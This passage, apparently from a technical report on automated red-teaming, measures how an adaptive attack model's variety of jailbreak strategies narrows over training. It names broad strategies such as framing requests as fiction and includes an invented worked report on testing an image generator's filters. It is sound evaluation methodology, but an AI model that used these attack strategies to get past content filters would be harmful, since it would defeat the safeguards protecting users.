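ADR stands for attack diversity retention, and $u$ is the number of updates. An ADR of 1 means the attacker has kept its original variety. After 24 updates, ADR was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in three runs. Over the same period, the share of requests for which the first attack succeeded against the original defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

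In two of the runs, variety first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its original level before falling below it. Someone who ran only a short experiment could have concluded that training makes attacks more diverse. Some of the later loss also reflects length, since the attacks grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length. Comparing attacks of similar length raised the final values for variety to between 0.68 and 0.72.

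Tava also assigned each successful attack to the most similar of seven strategies. The share of successes that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical rose from 14% in the first three updates to 63% in the last three, while the share that asked for the content in another format fell from 53% to 16%. The effective number of strategies, calculated with the entropy formula, fell from 3.8 to 3.0, a smaller loss of variety than the drop in distance suggests.

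The individual runs differ much more. Tava's entropy figures convert to an effective number of about 1.8 to 2.2 strategies at the end of the first run and 3.5 to 4.4 in the third. Both runs had an ADR of 0.63, so this measure can show the same loss of variety for an attacker that has nearly settled on a single strategy and one that still uses several.

Before training, the same attackers could break the original defender within eight attempts on 15% to 23% of the requests. After training, they could do so on every request. They covered more kinds of harm while using fewer kinds of attack. One would expect the same pattern from a replay search that works through a fixed list of prompts.

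The experiment didn't test a fixed defender or a reward for variety, so it can't show what caused the narrowing. Tava stopped the runs early, after seeing that variety had fallen below the chosen threshold, and no person checked the strategy labels. Still, variety fell by more than a third in all three runs, which is reason enough not to assume that an attacker that learns from success will keep exploring.

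Replay's effect on coverage probably depends on which attacks the software stores and rewards. A store that keeps the most successful attacks encourages the language model to copy them, while a grid like QDRT's reserves space for unusual ones. A direct test would give the same language model the same number of attempts with an ordinary store, a grid and no store, then compare how many confirmed failure types each version found.

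### A worked report for one test

The following figures are invented. A company tests an image generator with all its filters on. It lists six harm categories, five attack strategies and two languages, which gives 60 combinations. It then runs three tests: a random sample of real requests, a fixed number of independent prompts for each combination, and an adaptive search with replay.

| Item | Entry |
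|---|---|
| Target | Version 3, default settings, all filters on, 1 to 14 September |
| Range | 60 combinations; text prompts only, no uploaded photographs |
| Left out | 10 combinations in a category that the company can't lawfully test by generating images; it checked only the prompt filter |
| Violation | An image that breaks the written policy, according to at least two of three trained raters |
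| Ordinary use | 3,000 random requests, one image each; 70 images flagged, 12 confirmed (0.4%; 95% interval 0.2% to 0.7%) |
| Missed violations | None in 500 randomly chosen unflagged images, so up to 0.6% of unflagged images could be violations |
| Fixed tests | 60 prompts in each of 50 combinations, three images per prompt; 50 of 3,000 prompts succeeded (1.7%) |
| Adaptive search | 150 of 2,000 attempts succeeded (7.5%), with three images per attempt |
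| Combinations with a confirmed failure | 18 of the 50 tested |
| Effective number of strategies | 2.2, from 160, 10, 10, 10 and 10 successes |
| Chance that the next success is a new type | 12%, from six types seen once among the 50 successes in the fixed tests |
| Reliability across seeds | 30 successful prompts, 100 new images each; the median prompt was unsafe in 8% of images |

The three success rates measure different things, so the company shouldn't average them. The 0.4% estimates how often users see a violation. The 1.7% depends on the company weighting every combination equally, and the 7.5% is the rate that one search achieved in 2,000 attempts.

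For each of the 32 combinations without a failure, the fixed tests give an upper bound of about 5% on the chance that a prompt succeeds, or 7% if the judge and raters together catch only 70% of successful prompts. With 50 combinations, some of these bounds are likely to be wrong by chance. A bound that holds for all of them at once with 95% confidence is about 11%, before allowing for missed violations.

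The Good-Turing estimate uses only the fixed tests. Only three types appeared exactly once among the search's 150 successes, which would give an estimate of 2%, but that figure is low mainly because the search repeated itself so often. The seed test matters to anyone trying to confirm the findings, because a prompt that produces an unsafe image 8% of the time will produce none in three draws 78% of the time. A failed attempt to reproduce a finding therefore doesn't mean that the company has fixed the problem.

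From this report, the company could say that it found failures in 18 of the 50 combinations it tested and that its fixed tests were still finding new types of failure. It could not say what percentage of all the unsafe output it had found, because none of the tests measures the total.
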